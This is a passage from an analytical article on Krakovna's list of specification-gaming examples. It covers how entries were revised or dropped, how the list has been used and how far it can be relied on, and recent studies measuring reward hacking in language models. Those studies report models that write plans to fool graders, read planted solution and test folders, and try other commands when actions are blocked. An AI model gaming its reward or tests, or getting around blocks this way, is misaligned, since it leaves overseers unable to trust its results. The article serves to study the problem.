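Krakovna also revised individual entries. In November 2018, both Boing Boing and Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem* (2018) quoted the entry about a robotic arm that moved a table instead of sliding a block across it. Neither quotation mentions a training method, but the older copy adds that the arm learned through hindsight experience replay, a technique in which an agent treats the place it actually reached as if that had been the target. In September 2023, the entry about Bing's threats named the person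 threatened, the philosopher Seth Lazar. The later copy refers only to "a user", though it still lists Lazar as the source.

### What disappeared

At least four examples have dropped off the list:

| Example | Last seen | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers | November 2018 | Both copies |
| Self-driving car that spun in circles | November 2018 | Both copies |
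| Mushrooms in alternating order | Older copy | Later copy |
| Roomba that drove backwards | September 2023 | Later copy |

In the skin-lesion case, which Hackaday describes, programmers wanted a skin cancer model to recognise malignant lesions, but it learned that lesions photographed next to a ruler were more likely to be malignant. Kottke and Boing Boing both quote the entry from the spreadsheet, so it was on the list when they published.

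Krakovna doesn't seem to have published reasons for any of these removals. The skin lesion and mushroom entries are both cases of dataset bias, which she may have decided to exclude. If so, she did it in two steps, since the mushroom entry was still there after the skin lesion entry had gone. She kept the entry about a program that worked out image labels from the images' location on a hard drive. The later copy gives that program's intended goal as classifying images by content and its misspecified goal as classifying them correctly. The mushroom entry could have been rewritten in the same way, so the new layout didn't require its removal.

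That explanation doesn't work for the other two. The self-driving car earned reward for speed and learned to spin in circles, which fits the definition about as well as the boat race does. The Roomba's owner connected it to a neural network, with rewards for speed and penalties for hitting the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. This is also a clear case, and rosehadshar had picked it out as one of the few on the list that might count as real-world examples.

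The Roomba entry may have been removed because its sourcing was weak. The story comes from a tweet, and the older copy credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on. But the later copy still relies on a Hacker News comment for the hard-drive case and a Reddit post for one of the Bing entries, so Krakovna can't have applied a strict rule against informal sources. Or the copyist may have lost the Roomba row by accident, given the state of the later copy. The car entry can't have been lost that way unless two copyists independently dropped it.

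### The list in 2026

The blog post was still online on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved it, and linked to the spreadsheet and the submission form. A note at the top now refers readers to the 2020 DeepMind article and a talk from an AI safety course for a more detailed introduction. A LessWrong post from 7 July 2026, about language models in a version of the Milgram obedience experiment, still linked to the cross-post.

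None of this shows that Krakovna is still adding examples. The last dated evidence of the list's contents is rosehadshar's comment from September 2023, and the newest sources in the later copy are also from 2023. Since then, the list may have grown well beyond 69 entries or hardly changed.

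## What has the list been used for, and how far can it be relied on?

Krakovna has used the list mainly to argue that specification problems need general solutions. In her comment for LessWrong's review of 2018 posts, she wrote that people who hear a single example often suggest how to close that loophole. With 50 examples, they can more easily see that this approach doesn't scale. Fifty loopholes also look much less obvious in hindsight than a single one may. She found this useful for explaining Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it.

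### What fifty loopholes show

The variety of the cases supports part of this argument, that competent people regularly overlook something when they write down an objective. The cases come from many research groups over several decades and involve quite different algorithms, so one careless designer or one defective method can't explain them.

But 50 loopholes spread over about 50 systems are not the same as 50 loopholes in one system. Whether patching scales depends on how many loopholes are left after the designer closes the first. Suppose that a task has $n$ possible loopholes and that the designer overlooks each one independently with probability $q$. The chance that at least one stays open is

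$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 5 percent, this comes to about 14 percent for a task with three possible loopholes and 92 percent for a task with 50. Complicated tasks presumably have more loopholes, so Krakovna's conclusion is plausible for them, where it matters most, but the list doesn't provide $q$ or the number of loopholes. In some of its cases, such as GenProg, patching eventually worked. The organisms that "played dead" are better evidence for her conclusion, because they got around Ofria's first fix and he had to redesign the test.

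In their 2020 DeepMind article, Krakovna and colleagues give another reason to distrust patches. A better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed, so a specification that works today can fail when the algorithm improves. In the formula, a better algorithm increases $n$.

### Sourced examples for conversation

Other people reported a simpler use in the LessWrong review. One reviewer often had to explain the basics of AI risk in conversation and used to make up examples on the spot. The reviewer was confident these were representative but couldn't say they had actually happened, which weakened the point. The list provided real cases with sources that the other person could look up. Another reviewer valued the list as a "proof of concept" that something can go wrong.

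One reviewer loved reading the examples but declined to rate the list as important, because it seemed obvious that systems would behave this way. That is reasonable for someone who already accepts the argument, but Krakovna was thinking of people who don't. She concluded that safety resources have more impact when they are fun and easy to engage with.

### The 2020 DeepMind article

The DeepMind article, which drew on the list, aimed to explain the problem to machine learning researchers, especially those in reinforcement learning. It presents specification gaming as a good sign for someone developing algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given, but says the same ingenuity is a problem for someone who wants the Lego blocks stacked.

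Krakovna and colleagues then discuss the causes, including badly shaped rewards and flawed reward models. A reward model learns from human feedback what to reward. People can often judge an outcome more easily than specify it, but the model may still be wrong because the feedback was mistaken or because the model generalises poorly. Further feedback can correct some of these errors.

Simulator bugs are another cause. In one case, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Real robots can't exploit simulator physics, but the article argues that designers make false assumptions outside simulators too. For example, the designers of a traffic-routing system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, or never think about it. Such a system might also nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, which would change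 the preferences it was supposed to satisfy. The article leaves three problems open: how to capture a human idea of a task in a reward function, how to avoid or correct false assumptions, and how to prevent reward tampering.

One reader on LessWrong complained that the article offered reinforcement learning researchers nothing to do. Its diagrams label specification gaming "valid" within algorithm design, so a specialist in algorithms might conclude that someone else should solve the problem. In a later discussion, the reader and others found one piece of advice for reinforcement learning researchers, which was to talk to safety researchers before deploying a system in the real world. The complaint is fair to the diagrams but a little unfair to the text, which raises the algorithmic question of whether researchers could design agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

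### Citations in research and policy

Academic authors can cite the list to establish that the problem exists before turning to their own subject. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) quotes Krakovna's definition and illustrates single-agent failures with entries from the list, such as GenProg's empty list. Manheim also cites the original sources for these cases. The rest of the paper is about failures that arise when several systems interact, which the list hardly covers.

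Rudner and Toner (2021) point to the list for more examples in an endnote to *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system actually does (the revealed specification). The list's entries are cases where the system's behavior exposes a gap between what the designer wanted and what the designer wrote down.

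Rudner and Toner also suggest a limit to the list's relevance. Simple cases, such as a robot exploiting its simulator, usually become obvious long before deployment, so they matter more to engineers than to policymakers. Rudner and Toner worry more about subtle errors that appear only over a long time or at large scale. One example in their brief is a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's". Someone has to notice a failure before it can go on the list, and people notice a boat going in circles more easily than a slightly biased rating.

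### Selection and sources

The list can't show how often specification gaming happens, because contributors sent in cases that were striking, and nobody counted the less striking failures or the systems that behaved as intended. For the same reason, the mix of evolutionary and reinforcement learning entries doesn't show which method is more prone to gaming.

The sources also vary in quality. Roughly a quarter of the entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the older copy, cite something other than a research paper, including YouTube videos, company blogs, a set of slides, a tweet and a Hacker News comment. A video of a simulated creature snapping through the ceiling is still fairly direct evidence that it did so, but the Hacker News comment about the program that read image labels from a hard drive is only somebody's account.

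Writers who use the list don't always mention this difference. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier links to the list and presents the backwards-driving robot vacuum as fact, citing only the tweet. He also calls the car that spun in circles "a real example" and cites another tweet. Both cases are among those no longer on the list.

Summaries can misstate even well-sourced cases. Like the later copy of the list, the DeepMind article wrongly described the Lego arm's reward as increasing with height. A reader asked why, in that case, the arm hadn't put the red block upside down on top of the blue one. One of the article's co-authors replied that the reward was a fixed amount, with a threshold of 3 centimetres, and promised to correct the wording.

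#### The "Superweapons" entry

At least one entry is probably not specification gaming. In the space game Elite Dangerous, computer-controlled ships began attacking players with overpowered weapons, including a rail gun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. The older copy credits Armstrong's post, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, which quotes the game's community manager blaming "some form of networking issue".

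A commenter on Armstrong's post looked into the story and concluded that no learning was involved. Games like this seldom use reinforcement learning for their opponents, which are meant to be fun to fight and can cheat if they need to be stronger. Neither the forum post nor the news coverage mentioned learning, and players described the weapons as random and somewhat rare.

The commenter also found an explanation by Mark Allen, one of the game's programmers. Each weapon stored a pointer to the data that described it. When control of a ship passed from one player's machine to another, a bug could leave the pointer aimed at a different weapon's data. The game then combined the two. In many cases the effect was only visual and did no damage.

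This objection seems decisive, because no algorithm was searching for a better score and so there was no objective to game. The spreadsheet kept this example but left out Armstrong's mascara case, the only other one the commenter objected to.

The older copy cites Kotaku's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016), which blames a bug despite its headline, and the entry quoted the line about networking. The later copy, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, omits that line, lists the type of system as "Unknown", and says the AI "exploited bug to craft overpowered weapons". The change may be the copyist's abridgement, but it makes an accident look like a strategy.

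#### The Bing entries

The two entries about Microsoft's Bing chatbot are harder to judge. In one, the chatbot insisted that a date in December 2022 was still in the future, and in the other it threatened a user. The later copy lists the misspecified goal for both as outputting the most likely next word.

There is a reasonable case for including them. Rudner and Toner call predicting the next word a powerful but "far from perfect" proxy for giving sensible answers, which is what developers want from a chatbot. The text that language models learn from includes quarrels and threats, so a threat could be a likely continuation of a hostile conversation. If so, the chatbot did what its training rewarded, even though its designers wanted something else.

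The difficulty is that nobody showed that the threat scored well. In next-word training, a model reads existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the word that actually came next. In a live conversation there is no existing text to compare with, so the threat received no score under this rule. By contrast, the boat's points were on the screen.

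*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the paper by Shah and colleagues, discusses a similar problem with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings. InstructGPT was meant to be harmless but would give advice on robbing a grocery store. Its trainers had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so some raters might have scored such answers highly. The post suggests asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model had learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, which is goal misgeneralization. If not, the behavior was specification gaming.

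The entries don't give the details of Bing's training needed to apply this test. If Microsoft also trained the chatbot on human ratings, as developers usually do, next-word prediction wasn't its whole objective. And if a bad reply counts as specification gaming just because the model was trained to predict the next word, almost any bad reply from a language model counts. The entry about the summarising model is much more convincing, because that model produced gibberish after being trained on a known automatic score.

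### Measuring reward hacking in language models

More recently, researchers have tried to count such behaviour instead of collecting examples. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with the boat race and two other cases from the DeepMind article, then turns to language models that cheat on coding tests. Some of these models write out plans to fool the grader, so the old objection to the word "gaming" is weaker for them than for the boat.

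Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model works in customer service and has to end each conversation with a link for rating its performance. Some simulated customers are friendly and others are belligerent. If the model leaves out the link in a share $o_b$ of the belligerent conversations and $o_f$ of the friendly ones, its gaming rate is

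$$\max(0,\; o_b - o_f).$$

Subtracting $o_f$ means that a model that simply forgets the link equally often with everyone doesn't count as gaming.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them. The list can't support this kind of comparison because it doesn't record how similar systems behaved under the same conditions.

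In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder with the solution and the tests into each of 89 computing tasks and automatically recorded whether the agent opened those files. They then varied the instructions. For two of the five models, the table shows the share of runs in which the model used the folder.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
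| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| General warning to avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Explicit ban on reading the folder | 0.0% | 16.3% |

Gemini's increase after the general warning may be due to chance, since each condition had at most 89 runs. Naming the loophole had a much clearer effect, which bears on Krakovna's argument about patching. A developer who knows about a loophole can forbid it with some success, but one who hasn't thought of it can only give a general instruction not to cheat, which works less well.

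Even with automatic detection, whether a behavior counts as a hack depends on what the user intended. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user and offered to redo the task without them. Roth and colleagues count opening the test files as a hack, but some users would have been happy with the result.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks, the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in one and at most 2 percent in the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns against pooling such figures. It recommends that researchers report how they decided what counted as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Such differences between tests probably help explain why studies disagree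 about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

Rogero also reports evidence about repeatedly patching a single system, which the list mostly lacks. When researchers working on Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. This supports Krakovna's argument more directly than 50 unrelated cases do.

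A benchmark with planted shortcuts, however, can only count the shortcuts that its designers thought of. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark counts an agent that cheats in any other way as honest, so their rates are lower bounds. The list is better at recording shortcuts that nobody expected. In one case from the older copy, researchers wanted an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, which a benchmark designer would be unlikely to plant as a test.
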